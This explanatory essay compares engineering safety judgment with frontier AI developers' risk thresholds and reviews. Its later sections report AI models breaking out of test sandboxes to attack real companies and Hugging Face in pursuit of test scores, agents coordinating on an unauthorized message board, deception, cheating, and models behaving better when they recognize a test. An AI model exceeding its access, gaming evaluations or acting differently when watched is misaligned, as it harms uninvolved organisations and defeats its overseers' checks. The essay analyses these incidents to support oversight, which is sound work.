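Engineers can't establish the strength of the ground under a city by breaking a sample, because soil varies from one borehole to the next. An engineer who assumes the worst everywhere wastes a great deal of concrete. Ralph Peck, an American expert on soil mechanics, described an alternative in *Advantages and Limitations of the Observational Method in Applied Soil Mechanics* (1969). The engineer designs for the likely conditions, measures what happens during construction, and keeps a remedy ready in case the ground is worse than expected.

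Suppose a contractor is digging a deep basement next to a row of houses. The engineer expects the wall that holds back the soil to move 20 millimeters. In the worst plausible soil it would move 60, enough to damage the houses, unless the contractor added a third row of steel props to the usual two. She could proceed as follows:

1. Design for two rows, and calculate how far the wall should move at each stage in likely soil and in the worst soil.
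2. Set a limit, say 30 millimeters, at which the third row goes in.
3. Keep the extra props on the site, and name the person who can order their use.
4. Measure the wall every day and compare the readings with the predictions.

The crew installs a row of props if the wall moves more than 30 millimeters, but the client saves the expense if the movement stops at 20. *What is the observational method?*, an article from Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers, notes that people often think of the method as a response to unforeseen trouble, although engineers can also plan it from the start to avoid overdesign.

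The method works only if:

warning time > time to notice + time to decide + time to act

If the wall moves 2 millimeters a day, it takes 15 days to go from 30 millimeters of movement to 60. A crew that needs a day to take the readings, a day to decide and four days to install the props has nine days to spare. If the soil loses its strength suddenly and the wall moves 30 millimeters overnight, the readings come too late for the crew to install the props. Peck warned about progressive failure, in which one part gives way and overloads the next. He also advised against using the observational method unless the designer had a plan for every unfavorable situation the measurements might reveal.

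The engineers at Quebec had two weeks of warning, but they had not agreed on a limit for the bowing or prepared a remedy. They spent the time arguing over whether the bends were new. A limit set in advance would have made that argument much harder to prolong.

OceanGate's sensors amounted to two different attempts at the observational method. The acoustic alarm was supposed to warn the pilot to surface. The *Titan* would have needed about an hour and a half to return from the depth where it imploded if it rose as fast as it had descended. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*, nobody had shown that the alarm would consistently sound early enough. By contrast, OceanGate had 11 months between the bang and the last dive to act on the strain readings, but it misread them and had never decided what reading would require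 it to retire the hull.

### Distance and containment in place of experience

Nuclear engineers in the 1950s had almost no record of reactor accidents, and could hardly collect one by trial and error. They began by keeping people away. In 1950 the US Atomic Energy Commission's safety advisers proposed a rule of thumb for the size of the empty zone around a reactor:

radius in miles = 0.01 × √(heat output in kilowatts)

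A small reactor producing 30,000 kilowatts of heat needed an exclusion radius of 1.7 miles. A large power reactor producing 3 million kilowatts would have needed 17 miles, which would have ruled out most sites near the cities it was meant to supply.

Containment buildings, designed to hold in whatever escaped from the reactor, allowed reactors to be built closer to where people lived. *The Commercial Demand is Born* describes how regulators worked out the draft rules. They assumed a severe accident, estimated how much radioactive material it would release, assumed the containment building would hold, and calculated how the weather would spread whatever still leaked out. They used the resulting doses to determine the size of the area that had to be empty and of the surrounding area that could have only a few residents.

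This approach made up for the lack of experience because engineers did not need to know how an accident would begin. An unforeseen valve failure and an operator's mistake could lead to the same assumed release. In 1957 the commission reported that even the destruction of a reactor's core would not endanger the public "unless two additional lines of defense were also breached" (NRC, 2016). Engineers came to call this defense in depth, though NRC historians found that experts disagreed about which layers mattered most.

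The layers have to fail independently. If a single cause can disable all the layers, as with the control rods in the *Reactor Safety Study*, the risk can be far higher than the one calculated from their separate failure rates. By the late 1960s, reactors had grown so large that the commission's advisers doubted whether a containment building would survive a fully melted core. A meltdown might therefore destroy the last barrier as well as the first. At Three Mile Island in 1979, about half the core melted and the containment held. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami cut the power that several cooling systems depended on, and large amounts of radioactive material escaped.

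Layers of defense are also expensive, and they suit only hazards that walls and distance can keep away from people. A containment building, for example, could not have protected the people inside the *Titan*.

### When judgment carries over

The three failures and the methods that have worked suggest five conditions under which judgment formed on old designs is a good guide to a new one, whether the new design is a bridge, an airliner or a frontier AI model.

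1. **The precedents resemble the new design in whatever governs its failure.** Airplanes and the *Titan* shared a material, but the load ran in opposite directions. The Quebec Bridge looked like earlier cantilevers, but its weight and its huge chords set it apart.
2. **Engineers know the main ways it can fail.** A safety factor on a column's crushing strength does little good if the column buckles first. The Coast Guard found no sign that OceanGate had ever made a systematic list of how its hull might fail.
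3. **People see failures and near misses and report them.** OceanGate dismissed its engineering director soon after he refused to approve the cracked first hull. It also filed no incident report when the *Titan* became entangled in the wreck on the same dive as the bang.
4. **The design stays stable long enough to learn from.** OceanGate judged the acoustic signals from its last hull by those from earlier hulls and models, which it had made differently. The signals it was waiting for never came.
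5. **Tests reproduce the conditions of use.** De Havilland's overloaded cabin shows that a harsher test is not always a safer one.

A builder can rely on a joist table because a living-room floor meets all five conditions well. Few new technologies do, and engineers can make up for some gaps more easily than others. If they do not know how a machine will fail, they can put it behind a wall or far from people. If it has no close precedents, they can test samples until they break and build a record in small steps. But missing failure reports are hard to make up for, because engineers who do not hear about a failure have no reason to look for its cause.

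The conditions come from a few well-known disasters, so they don't establish how likely a design is to fail if it doesn't meet one of them. Many novel designs have succeeded, including the replacement Quebec Bridge, which had the same span as the one that collapsed but was much heavier. It opened in 1917 after a second fatal accident during construction.

Engineers can also apply the conditions to each part of a machine separately. The builders of OceanGate's hull had no close precedents for their work, but the makers of its replacement window did. After a fall damaged the first window, the company bought one in a standard shape from an experienced manufacturer, which used its usual materials and methods. The Coast Guard concluded that this window was probably strong enough for the depth of the *Titanic* and was unlikely to have caused the implosion.

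## How frontier AI developers judge that a model is safe enough

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the leading developers, release new ones several times a year. No government has fixed how much risk of catastrophe a model may carry, so the companies have written their own rules. Under any of these rules, someone at the company has to do four things:

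1. Choose which dangers to track.
2. Word a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model calls for stronger safeguards.
3. Test the model and decide whether it has reached the threshold.
4. If it has, decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

Tests supply numbers for some of this work, but every step also takes judgment.

### Which dangers count

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, covers four dangers. AI might help people make existing chemical or biological weapons, or invent new ones. It might also sabotage an organization that relies on it, or automate research so quickly that it upsets the global balance of power.

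Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, although OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks do. In February 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that the model had done so well on the company's hacking tests that the tests could no longer be used to track progress. With no threshold to apply, Anthropic promised harder tests and more monitoring. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

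Developers have also disagreed about whether to track persuasion as a danger. OpenAI removed it from its list of tracked dangers in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list five months later. AI developers haven't yet agreed on which dangers to plan for, whereas structural engineers agree that floors must carry crowds, even though they argue about how heavy a crowd to plan for.

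### The words that carry the decision

The table compares Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised that September.

| Developer | Example of a threshold | Standard for safeguards | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy |
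| OpenAI | "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | A "critical capability level", at which a model without safeguards may pose a "heightened risk of severe harm" | A safety case that the company finds adequate | An internal governance body |

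OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It doesn't say how improbable such harm must be before the safeguards are sufficient. The words "strong" and "sufficiently" leave that to judgment, much as "ample" did for Hoover's committee.

Anthropic's standard is also a recommendation to the whole industry rather than a promise. The company expects to meet it for known weapons, but says it cannot commit to following all its recommendations alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original 2023 policy defined safeguards meant to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would determine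 the pace of AI development.

Anthropic now says it will explain in regular risk reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Fischhoff would consider this the right kind of question, since it treats acceptability as part of a choice, but Anthropic answers it while also earning money from the models.

### When research counts as automated

Anthropic has had particular trouble wording its threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Anthropic also considers it crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

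Suppose developers normally triple their computing power and triple the efficiency of their methods each year, for a ninefold gain. If that rate doubled, they would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic compares the new rate with the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much.

In July 2026 Anthropic decided that a model does not cross the threshold if AI only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose progress would have slowed to a threefold gain a year without AI, and AI keeps it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the speed of progress, because a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains, but the overall pace has not risen. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might well continue without accelerating. This is a sensible way to look for runaway progress, but it also means that AI could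 be doing much of the research before a model crosses the threshold. Anthropic has revised its definition of the threshold twice since February and acknowledges that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### A survey of sixteen employees

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 under an earlier version of the policy, which had a lower threshold. A model would cross it if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

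Anthropic had built tests to show that its models were well short of this, but Opus 4.6 passed many of them. One task was to speed up a piece of software, and Anthropic estimated that an expert would need 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. Opus 4.6 made it 427 times faster with experimental scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work. On a set of small research projects, it scored 0.61, just above the threshold of 0.60 that the test's designer had chosen. It fixed an average of 21.2 out of 45 difficult software bugs, just under the threshold of 22.5.

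Anthropic based its finding "primarily on an internal survey" of 16 technical staff because most of the automated tests no longer provided useful evidence. It asked them whether the model would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it.

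Some of those five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent. For example, a person might say that the model could replace a researcher but could not handle a week-long task even with help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. The system card gave the result as 0 of 16.

Asking people about inconsistent answers is reasonable, but Anthropic describes following up only with those whose answers implied that the model was over the threshold. If five people misread the question in one direction, some of the other eleven may have misread it in the opposite direction.

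Anthropic said it was in "a gray zone" and that its case was weaker than for any earlier model. It also prepared the report on sabotage risk that its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published later in February, rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low".

### What the reviewers found

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed that part of the risk report. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, concludes that the evidence presented was inadequate to support the rating.

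The survey's most serious flaw was its answer options, the lowest of which was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 employees would have picked it even if each had put the chance at 40 percent, so a unanimous result was compatible with a risk far above what most people would call very low. METR recommended adding an option below 1 percent or letting people write in any percentage.

METR also doubted that employees could judge how AI affected their own work. In a trial it published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but the tools had made them 19 percent slower. METR considered the survey's sample small and its wording slanted. One table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months, which could have nudged people toward low answers. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed the five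 employees hard in the follow-ups, but it saw only summaries of those conversations.

One of the five never directly answered the question again. Anthropic judged that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the response with the others. In its original review, METR objected that this treated a missing answer as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50 percent after follow-up and one did not answer.

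The argument itself also had a gap that a better survey would not have fixed. Anthropic had reasoned that risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR replied that AI could speed up progress enormously by running all the experiments while people still chose the direction. METR also wanted an explicit argument for treating AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology.

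Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied substantially on its own tests of the model and on months of people using Opus 4.6 without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original report.

This agreement supports the release decision less than it may seem to, because the months of public use came after Anthropic had released the model and so could not have justified releasing it. Releasing the model before gathering this evidence did no harm here, but it would be a poor approach for a model whose first serious failure could be irreversible.

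### How the threshold and the evidence changed

METR expected Anthropic to correct the risk report by noting the missing answer and describing the assumed improvements to scaffolding as "modest". At the end of April, Anthropic also changed its policy to let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The policy's changelog does not connect this change with METR's work.

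A more important change had come before the review. In the system card, Anthropic expected "with high probability" that models could soon cross the threshold of replacing an entry-level researcher. Later that month it adopted a rewritten policy that raised the threshold to the work of "large, top-tier teams". This was partly defensible because the old threshold mainly triggered an analysis of sabotage, which the new policy requires in regular risk reports anyway. But any announcement that a model had crossed the threshold would now come much later.

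By August, Anthropic also had a test of how well models could substitute for its researchers. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), Mythos 5, then the company's most powerful released model, scored 50.3 percent, and Model 2, an unreleased model that staff were already using heavily, scored 62.8 percent. A score like this can show changes that a yes-or-no survey would miss. Yet Axios reports that Anthropic was less confident about automated research than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

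### From "very low" to "low"

In the August report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment here roughly means that a model acts on aims its developers would reject, for instance by sabotaging safety research. Axios reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three of them, in which Claude models got into real computer systems during tests.

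Anthropic's argument, as Mowshowitz presents it, breaks the risk from each kind of misalignment into three parts:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The company argued that these parts together implied a very low risk. It rated the risk "low" instead because it had become less certain of the argument, in effect adding a margin for mistakes in its reasoning.

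Anthropic claims that current models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, and acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Suppose an analyst puts the probability of hidden, severe misalignment at 1 in 100 and expects safeguards to miss 1 case in 10. The chance of an unprevented case is then 1 in 1,000. But if models can conceal what they are doing, both tests and monitoring will miss the misalignment, and both estimates will be too low for the same reason. The control rods in the *Reactor Safety Study* posed the same problem.

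Mowshowitz agrees that the uncertainty justified a higher rating, but he finds several of the arguments weak. Anthropic lists eight ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe and explains why each is unlikely. He objects that a company can prepare for eight dangers it has thought of and still miss a ninth.

Readers also cannot tell how big a step Anthropic took, because one person may take "very low" to mean 1 in 10,000 and another 1 in 100. The embankment experts' "minimum" and "maximum" were ambiguous in the same way. Ratings can also change in hindsight. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic corrected a February rating from "very low" to "low" after it found a gap in its safeguards.

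### Why developers want room for judgment

Developers have a serious case for not fixing all their safety rules in advance. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger protections for any model that reached a specified level of ability to survive and copy itself without human help. A year later the company concluded that this level of ability did not call for them. Rules written in advance can also miss new dangers, because the best tests change every few months. In 2024 Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance and began requiring an argument that each model was far enough from the thresholds for stronger protections.

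Anthropic's early policy had something like a safety factor, a sixfold buffer between the models tested and the level considered dangerous. Anthropic dropped it because the science of testing could not support a precise buffer. Engineers can defend a factor of 1.5 with decades of airplanes that held together, but nobody had comparable grounds for a factor of six.

Developers can also use discretion to be more careful than their rules require. Anthropic did so when it wrote the sabotage report for Opus 4.6, and again when it rated the risk from misalignment higher than its argument implied. Its policy also allows it to pause development even when no rule requires it.

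But the same discretion lets a company loosen a standard just as a model approaches it. In one of Anthropic's biology trials, experts with PhDs used a model to write instructions for reconstructing a virus, and graders counted the critical errors. Fewer errors indicate a more dangerous model. Anthropic had said that an average below 4.5 errors out of a possible 18 would be an important warning sign. The Opus 4.6 system card lowered that threshold to 1.8, explaining that the new figure better matched the difficulties people would face in a laboratory. The experts averaged 6.6 errors with Opus 4.6, so the change did not affect the decision about that model. But an average of 3 errors with a future model would have been a warning sign under the old threshold and will not be under the new one.

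The reason may be good, and Anthropic published both figures, so outsiders can challenge it. Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes relax a rule, but he thinks they should need much better grounds than they do now, especially when a release is pending. He takes the documents seriously but no longer literally. He expects a company to adjust a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless, and to act on an obviously risky model even if it is below the threshold. Anthropic's and OpenAI's release decisions have seemed good to him so far.

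The developers' argument is much stronger for changing tests than for changing standards. A test that no longer distinguishes one model from the next protects nobody. Raising the level of capability at which a model counts as dangerous changes the standard itself. ASME lets engineers use judgment on matters its boiler code does not cover, but not to overrule a mandatory requirement. Similarly, an AI developer could replace its tests whenever it likes but apply a looser threshold only to models it has not yet begun to train.

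### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but does not set an acceptable level. Companies can sign a code of practice from July 2025 to show that they comply, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have done. The code requires a developer to define measurable tiers of risk, explain how it will use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin for uncertainty. The developer proposes the tiers and the size of the margin itself, and may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

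California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and review whether their safeguards are adequate. The law covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, but it sets no maximum probability for them. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic" for much larger harms, such as threats to humanity's existence, and the company addresses the legal definition in separate documents.

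California officials can more easily penalize a company for breaking its own rule than for writing a weak one. Requiring companies to publish their rules still helps the public, because a company cannot quietly abandon a rule it has published.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that combined the best practices already in use would have scored 52 percent. Almost none of the frameworks stated a tolerable level of risk as a number. The scores predate Anthropic's rewritten policy, and they measure what companies wrote down rather than how carefully they behaved. A company could state the level of risk it is aiming for even if, as developers can argue, any probability it gave for a catastrophe would be mostly guesswork.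 The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets safety goals without claiming that it can measure whether they have been met.

### Who checks the company's judgment

At Anthropic, employees draft the risk report, colleagues criticize it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is adequate. The board and the trust usually learn of the decision afterward. They have to approve the report only if the company's case depends heavily on the risk that competitors' models already pose. At least 200 employees see the full text, and staff can report violations anonymously. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

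Anthropic requires a full outside review only when a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version of the report omits so much that readers could not judge the conclusion. People inside the company or its trust decide whether both conditions hold. Reviewers must not have a financial stake in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. The trust can also ask for a review at any time, but according to Mowshowitz it did not for the August report.

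METR's review shows that outsiders can criticize a developer in public even when the developer has some control over what they publish. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it removed nothing from the text. However, readers would probably never have seen a vetoed review, so one published criticism is limited evidence about how the arrangement works. METR wants future agreements to limit the developer's control to removing sensitive information. In a separate pilot with several companies, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its confidential information.

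Doubts about independence also come from inside the companies. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports wrote that month. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Its decision to hold back Astra in August supports the second claim, but one delay cannot show how its leaders usually treat warnings from safety staff. OpenAI could provide better evidence by publishing how often its leaders have rejected the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and why.

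## Whether frontier AI has the experience that engineering judgment needs

OpenAI's leaders could accept every recommendation from their safety staff and still decide badly if the staff had too little experience to judge well. Structural engineers can draw on the record of floors that have held crowds for a century. Frontier AI developers have a few years of very heavy use and a growing list of incidents, but no example of the catastrophes their policies are mainly meant to prevent.

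### Learning from each release

OpenAI argues that developers gain experience through what it calls iterative deployment, in which a company releases a system, watches how people use and misuse it, and applies the lessons to the next one. Its 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment* explains the reasoning. If powerful AI arrives in a single jump, developers can prepare only by treating weak systems as more dangerous than they look, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it held back its language model GPT-2. If AI improves gradually, as OpenAI now expects, the current system is the best guide to the next. Engineers who lengthen a bridge design a little at a time reason the same way, but they have to keep the steps small and measure the safety margin at each one.

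Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a very broad filter on biology questions, then spent several weeks rewriting the filter's rules. Waiting for a better filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Starting strict was sensible because an overly broad filter mostly inconveniences honest biologists, while a filter that is too narrow may let through answers that help someone make a weapon.

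Developers also learn from misuse of their models. In September, Anthropic (2026) published cases from the previous nine months in seven areas, including scams, hacking and biological misuse, and said it had used earlier cases to strengthen its safeguards. But only one case, which involved illicit copying, concerned the company's most capable model families, so the record provides little evidence about misuse of the strongest models.

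The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a broader reason to expect time for learning in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organizations change slowly, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital, for example, would want a system to do minor tasks reliably before trusting it with major ones, so it would discover many faults while they could do little harm. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control such systems with familiar methods such as monitoring, limited access and fail-safes.

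Their argument is strong for AI that cautious customers buy, but weaker for models that developers use internally before any customer has tried them. By August 2026, according to The Next Web, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its production software. The most serious AI incident of the summer also began at a developer.

### The incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw while the company was testing their hacking skills. TechCentral.ie reports that they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to steal information that would help them do well on the test. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's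 *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the attack mainly to a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with the firm that built the tests.

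In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company with the same name as the fictional one and accessed several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

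In the other major failure, The Next Web reports, Anthropic's filters that block help with biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on conversations with the contractors who give feedback on Claude. About 50,000 contractors had this unfiltered access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had screened the contractors, often poorly, and Anthropic acknowledged that someone planning an attack could probably have been hired.

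### How far one model predicts the next

Judgment carries over best when earlier designs resemble the new one in whatever determines how it fails. Anthropic's incidents support the view that successive AI models resemble each other in this way. Anthropic traced the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is doing, and to recklessness in pursuit of a task. It had already seen milder forms of both. Mythos Preview, an earlier model, had searched a computer's running programs for users' credentials. Opus 4.6 had also shown some warning signs. In February, Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported that Opus 4.6 seemed more willing than earlier models to deceive others when told to pursue a narrow objective single-mindedly.

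But the steps between models vary in size. Mowshowitz considers the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview equivalent to several releases. Behavior can also get worse from one model to the next. Anthropic scored models for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4, Mythos 5 about 4 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6, so anyone who judged Mythos 5 by its predecessor would have expected less bias than it showed.

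One likely reason is a choice Anthropic made in training. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and another version without them. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen before. Employees also found it much more usable. Anthropic released this version, partly because weak evidence suggested that the exercises made models lazy. It now calls removing them a mistake. An experienced profession might have recognized the small drop in scores as a warning, but nobody had much experience with such exercises.

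### Faults that nobody had listed

Engineers also need to know the main ways a design can fail, and AI developers have made some progress on this. In early 2026, METR examined the internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that their AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could make such a deployment hard to shut down, but it expected that to change within months. OpenAI's July incident fits this warning fairly well. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board.

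Other failures were missing from the lists. Anthropic had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained conflicting evidence about whether it was real. Its February risk report did not include the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic's main misalignment scenario assumes an AI that intends harm, while most of the damage at OpenAI was a side effect of models pursuing a test score.

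Even a known fault may be poorly understood. Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning in Mythos 5. Similarly, the designers of the Quebec Bridge knew that columns buckle but not how columns as large as theirs would.

### Months before anyone noticed

A profession learns from failures only if people see them and report them. Anthropic's disclosures, some of them summarized by The Next Web, show how long its problems lasted:

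| Problem | Time unseen | What Anthropic learned |
|---|---|---|
| Biological filters off for contractors | About 11 months | A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging, and similar gaps probably exist |
| Early Opus 4.6 attacks outside systems | About 7 months, from January to August | Its first search had missed a set of test records |
| Three other models attack outside systems | Up to 3 months, from April to July | It had relied largely on a single layer of defense |
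| Contractors use models without permission | Several weeks | It needed an outside tip to find the breach |

The first two attacked organizations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the attacks. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, complained in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught them.

Once one company did report a problem, however, another learned from it quickly, much as airlines learn from one another's accidents. OpenAI disclosed its incident on July 21, and Anthropic began its review on July 23 and found its first three cases the next day. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. It also published most of the Mythos 5 record and gave METR wide access for an independent investigation.

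But the first lesson was partly wrong. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, and was reassured that the research model had stopped. In September, it withdrew that explanation. Anthropic had accepted the models' statements that they believed they were in a simulation, although the models had considerable evidence that they were not. When researchers reran the research model from earlier points in the exercise, it usually continued the attack, so the original stop may have been luck.

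Outside scrutiny also changed how people understood OpenAI's case. They had thought that one or two agents attacked Hugging Face, but METR found about 700. METR's investigators returned to OpenAI's offices twice, once to fill gaps in the records they had received (METR, 2026).

Reporting still depends on each company's goodwill. When Anthropic had Mythos 5 review a draft of the August risk report, the model's review criticized the removal of an incident it described as among the most informative. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. METR admits that it left some unflattering claims out of its study of the four developers when the claims were not solidly defensible or especially relevant, partly to protect its relationships with the companies. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the worst ones.

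### Lessons about models already replaced

ASME spent four years writing its first boiler code. Frontier AI models change faster, so a lesson that takes seven months to learn may concern a model that few people still use. When Anthropic ran one of its simulations on eight released models in September 2026, the oldest had come out only that February. Anthropic had studied the January incident less closely than the others, partly because the model involved was old and the company had since changed its training considerably.

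Rapid change also makes outside checks and common rules harder to establish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. It says standards for outside assessment are only beginning to develop, and proposes a program to accredit auditors and a body to oversee them. Structural engineers already have licenses, codes and building inspectors, so an engineer does not have to decide alone what counts as competent work.

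Some parts of the system change more slowly than the models, so engineers can accumulate experience with them. A company can keep using the same monitoring methods, access controls and procedures for sealing a test environment. It can also slow down. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training exercises faster than it could check them, so it froze changes to them for about a month. It flagged more than 10 percent for faults and brought those back only after repairing them. Some faulty exercises still got through, in part because human reviewers dismissed automated warnings as false alarms.

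### Tests that models can recognize

Unlike a bridge, an AI model might behave better when it is being inspected. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude to cheat for high scores. Mowshowitz reports that this model cheated significantly less on one set of tasks when researchers presented those tasks as a test for cheating. When researchers told Mythos 5 that no outside observer would see its answers, it was more likely to admit that it might have done harm.

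Anthropic's simulations of the incidents gave conflicting results. In a copy of the exercise that led to the PyPI attack, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. But in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of the eight released models attacked. These included Mythos 5, which had already attacked real companies, so a developer who had run only that simulation would have cleared it.

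The lower rates for newer models are encouraging but hard to interpret, because those models acted harmfully only after their output correctly identified their surroundings as simulated. The results don't show how the models would act if they had correctly identified the target as real.

Models can also mistake the real world for a test, as Mythos 5 appeared to do. Training consists largely of simulated tasks, so Anthropic suspects that models tend to assume they are in a test when they are unsure. The accidental internet connection therefore produced better evidence than the planned tests, but it harmed companies that had not agreed to take part. The UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in one of its own tests, and the model took unauthorized actions there too.

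### What a record of quiet releases can support

When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers, it again relied partly on the model's public use. It would have been less confident without several weeks of use free of major incidents. Relying on this evidence is reasonable for faults that show up often, but a record without major incidents is weak evidence about rare disasters.

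If a developer has made ten releases without a catastrophe, the risk per release could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To support a claim that the risk is below 1 in 1,000, the developer would need about 3,000 comparable releases without a catastrophe. At ten releases a year, that would take 300 years, even if models stayed comparable.

This count includes only catastrophes, but near misses and tests of individual safeguards can provide much more information. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to attempt something dangerous and the safeguards to miss it. Over ten releases, monitors record 20 dangerous attempts, or two per release, and tests show that the safeguards miss 1 attempt in 100. The risk per release is then about 2 × 1/100, or 1 in 50. To reduce it to 1 in 1,000, the safeguards could miss only 1 attempt in 2,000. About 6,000 realistic test attacks without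 a miss would support that figure, and a developer could run those far sooner than release 3,000 models.

Automated testing makes this more practical. In October, Anthropic compared an automated system for attacking its biological filters with people who had competed for rewards to do the same. Across 24 comparisons, the system beat the best human attempt 23 times and matched it once. The system did in a day or two what had taken people weeks or months.

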